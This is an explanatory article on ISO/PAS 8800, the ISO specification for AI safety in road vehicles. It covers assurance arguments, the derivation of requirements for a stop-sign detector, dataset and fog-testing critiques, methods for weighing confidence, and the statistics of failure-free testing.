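# ISO/PAS 8800: Assurance Arguments and Safety in Operation for AI in Road Vehicles

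## What ISO/PAS 8800 requires and why it relies on an argument

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for artificial intelligence (AI) in the safety-related electronics of series-production road vehicles. It applies both to a neural network that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car and to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance. The developer must build an assurance argument, a structured case in which reasoning and evidence support claims about safety, and show that the residual risk (what remains after all safety measures) is acceptable. The specification sets no general pass mark. The developer's duty continues for as long as the vehicles are in use.

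PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs and offers a free preview with the foreword, the introduction and the table of contents. Some of the binding text is also public in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which restates many of the requirements while working through a traffic-sign detector. Richard Hawkins is a safety-case specialist at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field. A company that wants to claim conformity still has to buy the document, because the conditions for conformity, in clause 5, appear only in the paid text.

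ISO's technical committee for road vehicles (TC 22) prepared the specification through its subcommittee for electrical and electronic components (SC 32), where working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", is responsible for it. Use is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. ISO (2021) presented the project to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in September 2021, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the UN's informal group on AI heard a presentation on the finished text in June 2026. These presentations gave the document no legal force.

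### The standards it extends

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic equipment, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a coding error. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how likely the driving situation is) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for people to avoid the harm). A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management) and has no ASIL. The scope statement in ISO's *Road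 vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, a guide to the whole series, excludes "the nominal performance" of the equipment, which is how well it does its job when nothing has broken. The standard therefore does not cover a network that misses a cyclist at dusk while every chip and every line of code works as designed.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour even when nothing has broken. A typical insufficiency is a camera's inability to detect an obstacle in low sun. The initial screening of scenarios is stricter than in ISO 26262 because it does not consider exposure. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply the standard, any scenario with severity and controllability both above zero needs an assessment of its residual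 risk. The developer then compares that risk with an acceptance criterion, such as the function being at least as safe as a competent human driver.

Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe a case in which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to different results. A car with hands-off steering, a feature meant only for motorways, is on a similar road close to one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The engineers rate the event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 yields QM and no safety requirement. With the same S2 and C2, ISO 21448 calls for a residual-risk assessment. They conclude that an AI component rated QM still needs safety analysis. The case is constructed, and they assume that the residual risk exceeds the criterion, so it shows that the standards can differ in this way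 but not how often they do.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards without replacing either. For malfunctions, it adapts ISO 26262 to the AI system, the part of the vehicle's electronics that contains one or more AI models with their pre- and post-processing. Filling gaps in ISO 26262 was already an aim in the project proposal, BSI's *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which named the safe implementation of AI components and supporting processes such as the qualification of software tools. For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model of how errors arise in an AI system. Developers use this model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

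ISO/PAS 8800 also covers more systems than ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings. The engine control unit has no such awareness, so it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. For some simple AI technology, ISO accepts that ISO 26262 is enough by itself. The relevance of ISO/PAS 8800 depends on whether anyone can foreseeably place a safety requirement on the AI, either because the AI performs the driving function or because it serves as a safety mechanism for another function. The hands-off feature would therefore qualify despite its QM label, once the SOTIF analysis had produced a requirement for the perception software.

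### Why ISO asks for an argument

For conventional software, ISO 26262 can recommend methods of design, review and testing for each integrity level, and an assessor can check whether the developer used them. ISO judged that it could not write such a list for AI. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 says it was "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, because AI applications and their safety requirements differ too widely and the state of the art is "rapidly evolving". For example, a detection rate that suits a stop-sign detector would not apply to an engine controller, and a list of approved training methods could be out of date before the next revision. ISO therefore set out principles for a project-specific argument and left each developer to show why the chosen measures are enough for one system in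 one vehicle.

That does not leave the developer free to argue as they please. Among the requirements that Hawkins restates are these:

- The developer must trace every refined AI safety requirement (one made precise enough to test) to its origin. That can be a safety requirement handed down from the vehicle, an assumption or a critical scenario, or else a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
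- The developer must justify that the refined requirements are reasonable, and that the selected AI technology is capable of meeting them.
- An argument must support the effectiveness of the chosen design and development measures.
- Where the AI system falls short of its requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space (the range of situations and sensor data it has to handle), the developer must report this to the team responsible for the larger vehicle system.
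- For random hardware faults and classic systematic faults, the developer must fulfil ISO 26262.

Only the last of these refers the developer to a conventional rulebook. The others mostly require the developer to give a reason or disclose a weakness, and none specifies a number. The drawback is that an assessor has to judge a justification instead of checking off a prescribed method, and two competent assessors may judge the same justification differently.

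### What lies outside

The most important exclusion is the hazard and risk analysis of the vehicle. ISO leaves it to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving systems. The work on the AI system therefore begins with requirements that come from the larger vehicle system containing it, which the specification calls the encompassing system.

Hawkins uses stop signs to show how a vehicle-level safety analysis leads to a requirement on the AI system. An analysis in line with ISO 26262 sets the permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the system architect works out in how many frames the network must detect the sign for the vehicle to respond safely. Assumptions about top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which detection has to work. The resulting requirement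 is that the machine-learning component must detect the sign correctly, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign on the vehicle's planned path is within 80 metres. The argument for the AI system starts from this requirement. If the architect assumed too low a top speed, the car will run through the junction even if the developer correctly argues that the network meets the requirement.

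ISO also excludes mopeds and electronics unique to special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities. It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside detector, but the developer must consider how such equipment interacts with the AI on board. The specification has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It concentrates on machine learning and covers principles rather than the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

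### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance argument has three basic parts. The claim is a statement about safety that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. The argument in the narrow sense is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here is a small example, with Hawkins's stop-sign requirement as the claim and the other two lines added for illustration:

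- **Claim:** The component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- **Argument:** The test images represent the roads, weather and light in which the vehicle will drive, and the developer kept them out of training, so the rate in the test is a fair estimate of the rate on the road.
- **Evidence:** A report of the test, with the detection rate for each condition.

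People tend to leave the middle line unwritten, and much of the difficulty is in that step. The report may be accurate and still not support the claim if the developer collected all the images in summer. A real argument has many such steps. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how the automotive standards define safety. This means that society would not judge any remaining risk unacceptable in the given context. The developer divides that claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each one.

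Engineers usually draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language that Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A claim is called a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how lower goals together support a higher one. A "solution", in a circle, points to an item of evidence. Side symbols hold the context, assumptions and justifications on which a goal or strategy depends. Arrows with solid heads run from each goal down to what supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to the side symbols. In the example, the 95% requirement would go in a rectangle and the test report in a circle. The statement that the images represent real driving would go in an oval marked as an assumption, where a reviewer can see and challenge it. The notation makes gaps in the argument easier to find, but a clear diagram can still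 contain a bad inference.

Annex B of ISO's final draft of August 2024, an example argument for machine learning, uses much the same vocabulary. Its headings refer to numbered assumptions, strategies and items of evidence. They also refer to assurance claim points, which mark where the developer separately justifies trusting one of these elements.

### The clauses in brief

The core of the specification runs from clause 8 to clause 14.

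| Clause | Subject | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Assurance arguments | How to structure and evaluate the argument |
| 9 | Derivation of AI safety requirements | Supplies the claims about the AI system |
| 10 | AI technologies, architecture and development measures | Reasons to think the design can meet the requirements |
| 11 | Data | Evidence about the datasets for training and testing |
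| 12 | Verification and validation | Test results |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Causes of AI errors, and measures against them |
| 14 | Measures during operation | Keeps the argument valid once vehicles are in use |

Clauses 5 to 7 cover conformity, basic concepts and the management of AI safety, and clause 15 covers confidence in development frameworks and tools. Clauses 7 to 15 each end with a list of work products, the documents or other results the developer must produce.

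Clause 8, the binding text on what an argument must be, takes up about six pages, going by ISO's table of contents. Clauses 9 to 13, which cover the work that yields evidence, take up more than fifty. Annex B gives a fourteen-page worked example of an argument, but ISO labels it "informative", which means that developers don't have to follow it.

In the lifecycle as Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, the developer starts the assurance argument together with the safety requirements, before working on data and models, and revises both in response to later findings. If a team writes the argument only after testing has finished, it is too late to use it to change the design.

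### Where the document stands now

ISO published the specification on 13 December 2024 and marked it "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. It had planned to replace the specification with two parts, also publicly available specifications, but abandoned both. It closed the project for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* on 16 March 2026. By then it had already received a proposal, dated 3 March, to turn the general requirements into a full International Standard.

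On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two such projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, or ISO 8800-1, will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, or ISO 8800-2, will contain the AI safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology. ISO foresees "subsequent parts" with application examples and more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO has not said in either scope statement how many parts there will be, or which will cover assurance arguments and operation. Since the lifecycle in the 2024 document includes both, the general duties may well be in part 2 and the detail for machine learning in a later part, but this is a guess.

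The same working group began two technical reports on 2 June 2026, which will offer guidance but no requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as ISO/AWI TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and ISO/AWI TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The British committee's list of projects, BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, still shows both at the proposal stage.

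Until the new parts appear, the 2024 specification is the text to work from, but ISO 26262 is being revised. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the new part 10 on 14 October 2026, and BSI opened public comment on parts 7, 8 and 9 the same day. In the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, Annex C, which sets out where ISO 26262 needs adapting for machine learning, refers to the 2018 edition. Developers building an argument now should record which edition of each document they rely on.

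## Building the argument and gathering its evidence

Hawkins works through a constructed example, a stop-sign detector. The example covers one pass through a process that developers would repeat many times, and it stops before the vehicle goes into use. It is still detailed enough for a reader to check each step, and several need more support than Hawkins gives them.

### Fixing the context

An assessor first has to know what the system is and where it will operate. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, devote a separate branch of the argument to describing the system, its operational design domain (ODD, the conditions in which a driving function is designed to work) and its expected behaviour. They do this because an outside assessor lacks much of the knowledge that a company's engineers carry in their heads.

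Hawkins's AI system prepares the camera image, draws a box around each object and labels what is in it. The preparation step may reject images that are too dark or too noisy, so the network's developers can assume that it never receives them. The argument should include this assumption and its condition, that the rest of the vehicle responds safely when the system rejects an image. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a preparation step without AI falls under ISO 26262 even when it is inside the AI system, while the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

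The developer then defines the input space semantically and syntactically. The semantic definition, which Hawkins takes from the ODD, covers the roads, weather and signs, so a move to another country changes it. The syntactic definition covers the data itself, such as the size and resolution of the images, and changes with a new camera.

### From vehicle requirements to test criteria

In addition to detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, the team responsible for the encompassing system sets two requirements for stop signs:

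- Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that it reports no sign in more than 99% of such frames.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The limit on false detections is weaker than it looks, because at 30 frames a second an error rate of 1% produces a false detection about every three seconds. The vehicle therefore has to combine several frames, or use other information such as its GPS position, before it brakes.

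The network draws boxes in an image rather than measuring in metres, so Hawkins refines the three requirements into criteria that a machine-learning engineer can test. The main one is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are real, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the network reports. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

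The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the engineer chooses a cut-off below which detections do not count. A lower cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all object classes, and a perfect detector scores 1. For stop signs alone, there is only one class, so the two values are equal.

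A score of 0.90 does not show that the detector meets the 95% requirement. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the area under the curve cannot exceed the detector's highest recall. The score therefore shows only that recall reaches at least 0.90 at some cut-off. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm would pass, but it would miss twice as many signs as the vehicle requirement allows. Hawkins says that the developer must justify the 0.90 against all three vehicle requirements, partly by calculating distances from the video images, but gives no figures. An assessor should ask for the recall, precision and position error at the cut-off the vehicle will use.

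Another requirement extends the 0.90 to variations in six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is either absent or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign is unobscured, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and damage to it is absent, minor or severe.

### Missed frames and missed signs

The 95% requirement is also problematic because it applies to individual frames, while the vehicle-level analysis limits missed signs. The number of signs missed at a given frame error rate depends on how the errors are distributed across frames.

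Suppose the camera captures a sign in *n* frames and the network misses it in each frame independently with probability 0.05. The probability of missing it in all of them is 0.05ⁿ, which is about one in ten trillion for ten frames. A car at 50 km/h takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres, so there would normally be many more than ten. Now suppose the network misses 5% of signs in every frame where they appear, perhaps because they are faded or half hidden, and always detects the others. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the per-frame detection rate is again 95%, but the car fails to detect one stop sign in twenty. A third network might miss every sign for the first 5% of the approach, which shortens the warning distance by four metres.

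All three networks meet the requirement. Real errors are likely to cluster to some degree, because consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same angle. The developer should therefore add a limit on signs missed altogether, or on consecutive missed frames.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, set a limit of the second type for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. They require the probability that the car leaves its safe area to be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this to a perception failure in which the estimated position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The network's probability of failing in all 143 frames must be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that errors reinforce one another by a factor of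 1.05, which lowers the permitted error rate to 2.7% of frames, from the 86% that independent errors would allow.

The derivation can be checked, and it has weak points. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the last, reproduces the 2.7%, but about halfway through the factors exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the required accuracy at 0.889, an error rate of 11%, arguing that other parts of the architecture and the validation results make up the difference. Yet they base the limits for recall (above 0.910) and precision (above 0.995) on the stricter 2.7%. They also accept that no such calculation covers a systematic failure, which can persist with certainty once a particular input triggers it. They require developers to eliminate these failures and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals a reproducible one.

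### The evidence and the pattern that connects it

Clause 8.5.2 of the specification is titled "Categories of evidence", but ISO has made only the heading public. Loba and colleagues cite the neighbouring clause 8.5.1 for the distinction between a product argument, based on features of the system itself, and a process argument, based on how the organisation developed and assessed it. Hawkins gives a more practical idea of what a developer has to collect by listing work products, which include the known insufficiencies of the AI system and the parts of the input space where they occur, safety analyses of the datasets, and verification and validation reports.

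Annex B has a similar gap. The August 2024 draft lists an "Assurance argument pattern for supervised machine learning", meaning training on labelled examples, but ISO's preview does not include the pattern. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, provides a closely related public pattern that separates two claims. The first is that the model satisfies the machine-learning requirements, which verification supports. The second is that these requirements are a valid development of those from the vehicle, which validation supports. Arguments about the data and the training connect to the first claim at assurance claim points. Separating the claims is useful because a model can satisfy a requirement that is wrong. In the stop-sign example, a test score above 0.90 would support the first claim, but the missing link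 between 0.90 and 95% of frames would undermine the second.

Hawkins builds the stop-sign argument in five fragments that follow much the same logic. They cover the vehicle requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, the model and the verification. The main results support these claims:

| Claim | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| The images resemble those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, but with comparable performance and identical resolution |
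| The signs in the images occur on UK roads | The team removed irrelevant signs from the German images |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, including hidden parts | Training for the people who label the images, and random checks |
| The classes of sign are balanced | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the speed-limit images |
| The images cover the viable combinations of features | An analysis of the distribution, and synthetic images to fill a shortage |
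| The chosen model is suitable | A log of design decisions, their reasons and the scores in training |
| Mean average precision for stop signs stays at 0.90 or more in fog | The score held up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

### German images for a British car

The car is meant for the UK, but the dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads. The images cover 43 classes of traffic sign, and 20% of each class is set aside for internal testing.

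This is a reasonable start for the stop sign itself, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But British traffic keeps left, so roadside signs usually appear on the other side of the picture, and the objects that a network could mistake for a sign also differ. Hawkins's requirement for balance calls for an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK's 2016 traffic sign regulations. Rearranging the German classes cannot meet it, because removing German signs doesn't add British ones.

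A smaller doubt concerns the camera, because equal resolution does not rule out differences in lens distortion, exposure or colour. According to Hawkins's own note on the requirement, the images should also reflect the camera's mounting position, but the reported check does not cover it. A verification dataset recorded on British roads with the target camera would deal with both problems, but Hawkins does not say where the verification images come from.

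A more basic difficulty is that there are too few images. The six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or about 30 images for each. Hawkins wants the features represented in every class, and with 43 classes the average falls to 0.7 images per combination in each class. Some combinations are impossible or irrelevant, but the team would have to exclude about 520 to raise that average to one. Real images are also unevenly spread, and Hawkins found too few with heavy rain.

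The team filled gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They checked random samples of the AI-generated images. Good results on these images show that the network copes with simulated rain. Skoglund and colleagues add that the developer must validate the whole data-generation process and compare its output with real data.

The developer could also cover only pairs of values instead of every full combination. The six features have only 183 possible pairs, such as high fog with a severely damaged sign, and 52,000 images could cover those many times over. This would miss failures that need three conditions at once. Hawkins's verification dataset includes one such case, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which experts suggested because it is hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems. Shahbeigi and colleagues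 instead reduce the number of combinations by adding conditions one at a time and leaving out those that do not affect the model, such as air temperature for lane detection. They record every exclusion. An assessor can then challenge the exclusions, which is easier than judging an unsupported claim that the data is complete.

### Design and safety analysis

Hawkins's team starts with a YOLO ("you only look once") network from an autonomous truck and trains it further. The team justifies reusing the network by arguing that the two vehicles meet sufficiently similar driving scenes. It then trains many candidate models, discards those that fail the requirements on the internal test images, and chooses among the rest by weighing missed signs against false alarms. The chosen model's results on those images tend to overstate its performance, because part of its lead over the other candidates is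 luck. The final test therefore needs fresh data, which Hawkins has people outside the development team create.

System design can also reduce what the developer has to prove about the network. Skoglund and colleagues show this with an AI model that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to runaway overheating. They add a simple non-AI monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The strictest requirements can then go to the monitor, which engineers can develop and test by conventional methods. But the AI model keeps some safety requirements unless the monitor catches all of its failure modes. When they assigned the typical failure modes of sensors to the two parts, the AI side kept several, including estimates that stay stuck at a plausible value. The developer therefore still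 has to argue that the network is safe against those failures.

Safety analysis looks for the causes of AI errors and ways to prevent or control them. Engineers can adapt established techniques such as fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. When a test fails, Skoglund and colleagues have the developer estimate the effect on safety, find the root cause and correct it. Suppose the stop-sign detector often misses signs behind branches. If the training data contains few such signs, the developer can add more. If the camera cannot see enough of the sign from 80 metres, more training will not help, and the vehicle needs another source of information, such as a map.

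### Testing in fog

Hawkins treats fog as particularly difficult for the vehicle's sensors and sets a demanding goal: the component must be no less capable of spotting stop signs in fog than a competent human driver. The test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel *x* of an image with a haze colour *C*:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The amount of haze, ε, ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a single solid colour. The selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5, where each pixel is half original and half haze.

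The requirement, however, lists fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins does not say which of these corresponds to 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call ε a proxy for density and assume that the haze is uniform, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard formula, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance, gives a rough conversion if visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A haze level of 0.5 on a sign 80 metres away then means a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is only 100 metres, the haze level on the same sign is about 0.9. On this estimate, the test covers light fog but not the dense fog in which drivers struggle most. Hawkins reports no measurements of human drivers for comparison.

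The method's original results also show why such curves need careful reading. Paterson and colleagues measured the accuracy of networks that classify German speed-limit signs. Their two best networks appeared almost immune to haze for one speed limit, but only because both assigned a solid-coloured image to that class. The most accurate network on clear images (0.988) also became less accurate than the next best (0.984) once haze exceeded about 0.7. A developer who picks a model by its score in good weather may therefore pick the wrong one for fog. The method can use formal verification, which proves that no haze level up to a given limit changes the network's answer for a particular image. Paterson and colleagues did this for 30 images on each of two small networks. Such a proof covers one label for one image and does not apply to a detector's mean average precision across a dataset.

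### Who divides the vehicle's risk target

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They object that, at the first step, ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. ISO 21448 recommends this division for Level 3 and above but "stays vague" on how to do it. At lower levels, they argue, the driver can step in, which relaxes the targets enough for developers to test them on the whole vehicle. The abstract of *The missing link* (2022) describes the same gap: safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole system, but safety cases for perception components lack the argument that connects the components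 to those requirements.

Werling and colleagues fill the gap by measuring the uncertainty of each component and simulating the effect on the vehicle. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail zero, one and two times respectively, giving estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, the developer would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. This reduction in testing depends on independence, as it does with the stop-sign frames. If the sensors only fail two at a time, the same individual failure rates allow a combined probability of up to 3/1002, about 270 times higher. Werling and colleagues present independence as an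 assumption of a first analysis.

ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to report unmet or partly met requirements to the team responsible for the encompassing system. That team can then restrict the operating conditions, add a different type of sensor or revise the requirement. For example, Hawkins mentions requiring the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The first division of the risk target therefore doesn't have to be right, as long as its errors are found.

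But the duty applies only when the AI system falls short of its target, so there is nothing to report if the system meets a target that is too lenient. A detector that misses one stop sign in twenty for the whole time the sign is in view can meet the 95% requirement, and later validation confirms only that the AI system fulfils its allocated requirements once it is in the vehicle. The objection therefore still holds for targets that are too lenient. The safeguard is to obtain the calculation behind each allocated number and record its assumptions in the argument, especially any assumption that errors are independent.

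## Judging the argument when the model's behaviour is uncertain

An assessor has to decide whether a finished argument justifies its top claim, the absence of unreasonable risk. Some of the support is numerical, such as a detection rate, and the rest is reasoning about things nobody has measured, such as whether the developer has thought of every kind of sign the car will encounter. Clause 8.6 of the specification, "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", and clause 8.7, "Evaluation of the assurance argument", cover this judgement in about a page each. ISO has published only their titles, so the public record does not show how the binding text requires an assessor to weigh numbers against reasoning.

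The argument needs both test results and reasoning. A detection rate applies to the road only if the test images resemble it, and the team has to show by reasoning that they do. However carefully the team explains its choice of images, testing is still needed to measure how often the network fails. The assessor therefore has to check both whether the system meets each target and whether meeting it would make the car safe.

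### Where the doubt comes from

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems. It was written for the 2026 symposium of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which lists Simon Burton as convenor of the ISO working group responsible for the specification. The paper identifies gaps that engineers must close before autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. It concludes that extensions to conventional methods, combined in one framework, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

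For an assessor, it helps to separate four sources of doubt, because each needs a different remedy.

The specification may be incomplete. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, attribute the interest in machine learning to its potential for complex perception and planning tasks. Such tasks are also very hard to specify in full. In Britain, for example, a school crossing patrol holds up a round sign marked STOP. If the requirements mention only red octagonal stop signs, a network can satisfy all of them and the car may still not stop for the children. Further tests against the same requirements won't reveal the problem, because they have the same omission.

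The data may not represent the roads the car will use, for example if the images were taken in Germany and the car will be driven in Britain. More images from the same source would make the measured rate more precise, but it still might not apply to British roads. The remedy is to collect data where the car will drive.

A third doubt arises because the model is opaque. A reviewer can follow the steps that lead to an output in conventional code, but can't tell from a neural network's millions of learned numbers why it produced a given output. The network might recognise stop signs partly by the junction behind them, and would then do well in testing but fail at a temporary sign on a straight road. Because nobody can rule out such shortcuts by reading the model, good results in tested situations are weaker evidence about untested ones.

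Finally, the tests may measure the wrong thing. The stop-sign detector can reach its required mean average precision while missing more signs than the vehicle can tolerate. The developer then has to change the measure, because neither more data nor a better model would fix the problem.

### Assurance claim points

In Goal Structuring Notation, an assurance claim point appears as a small black square on the line between two elements. The square marks a place where the reasons for trusting the safety argument are given separately, which keeps the main diagram readable because it only has to show why the system is safe.

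ISO's August 2024 draft of Annex B lists an example of each of three kinds. The labels below are ISO's, but the questions are illustrations for the stop-sign detector, because the preview doesn't include the text of the examples.

| Claim point | What it supports | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| ACP-A2 | An assumption or context | The network's developers assume that it never receives images that are too dark. How many such images got past the preparation step in testing? |
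| ACP-S1 | An inference | The argument divides "all conditions" into six features, such as rain and glare. Why is dirt on the lens not a seventh? |
| ACP-E5 | An item of evidence | How often did two people who labelled the same test image disagree? |

Label errors can change the conclusion. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the true detection rate may be up to two percentage points above or below the measured one, so a measured rate of 96% would not show that the detector meets a 95% requirement.

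Each justification rests on further assumptions, so the developer has to choose which ones to justify. A sensible rule is to put claim points where a mistake would overturn the top claim. An assessor can test the selection by picking an assumption without a claim point and asking what would happen if it were false.

### Arguing against the claim

Developers who use claim points are still defending their own work, and people tend to find support for a view when they look for it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework tries to counter this by making objections part of the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to cars that use one AI system from camera to steering. Most of its authors work at the University of Warwick, and one is at the self-driving company Wayve.

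An objection in Assurance 2.0 is called a *defeater*. The developer must either answer it or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The framework also restricts each step of reasoning to one of five types:

- **Concretion** makes an abstract claim specific. "The car responds to stop signs" becomes a detection rate within 80 metres.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
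- **Decomposition** divides a claim into simpler ones, for instance by weather.
- **Calculation** supports a claim by quantitative reasoning.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test result or an analysis.

A *side claim* states why a step in the argument is valid. In the stop-sign example, the developer substitutes a mean average precision of 0.90 for the vehicle's 95% detection rate. The side claim would be that any detector that scores 0.90 also achieves the 95% rate. The defeater is that a detector can score 0.90 and still miss too many signs. The developer would have to change the criterion or show that the chosen detector does not miss too many.

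The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is a very high bar for machine learning because vehicles in use keep producing new information. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring confidence, managing the remaining doubt and handling defeaters are still difficult in practice with this framework. They contribute a template for finding claims, which divides the work into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment) and each phase into its development steps. It then applies six headings from manufacturing quality control to every step: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. The template makes it harder to forget a topic, but it does not establish whether a claim is true.

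*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes qualitative methods of assessing confidence, which rely on expert judgement, from quantitative ones, which give confidence a numerical value. In a qualitative method, a doubt, or defeater, either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. That suits the substitution above, where one counterexample is enough, but it is less suitable for a concern that the test images contain slightly too little rain.

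Subjective logic can represent partial doubt. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, the usual conversion is

b = r/(r + s + 2),  d = s/(r + s + 2),  u = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With eight observations in favour and none against, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. Reporting both values shows the difference between a lack of evidence and evidence against the claim, which a single percentage would hide. The method's weakness is that someone has to decide how many observations an expert review is worth, and the result can be no better than that decision.

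### What testing without failures can show

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and the true probability of failure in each trial is *p*. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The same formula works for hours of driving if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 hours. Twenty test cars driving eight hours a day would take just over six months. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 hours in total.

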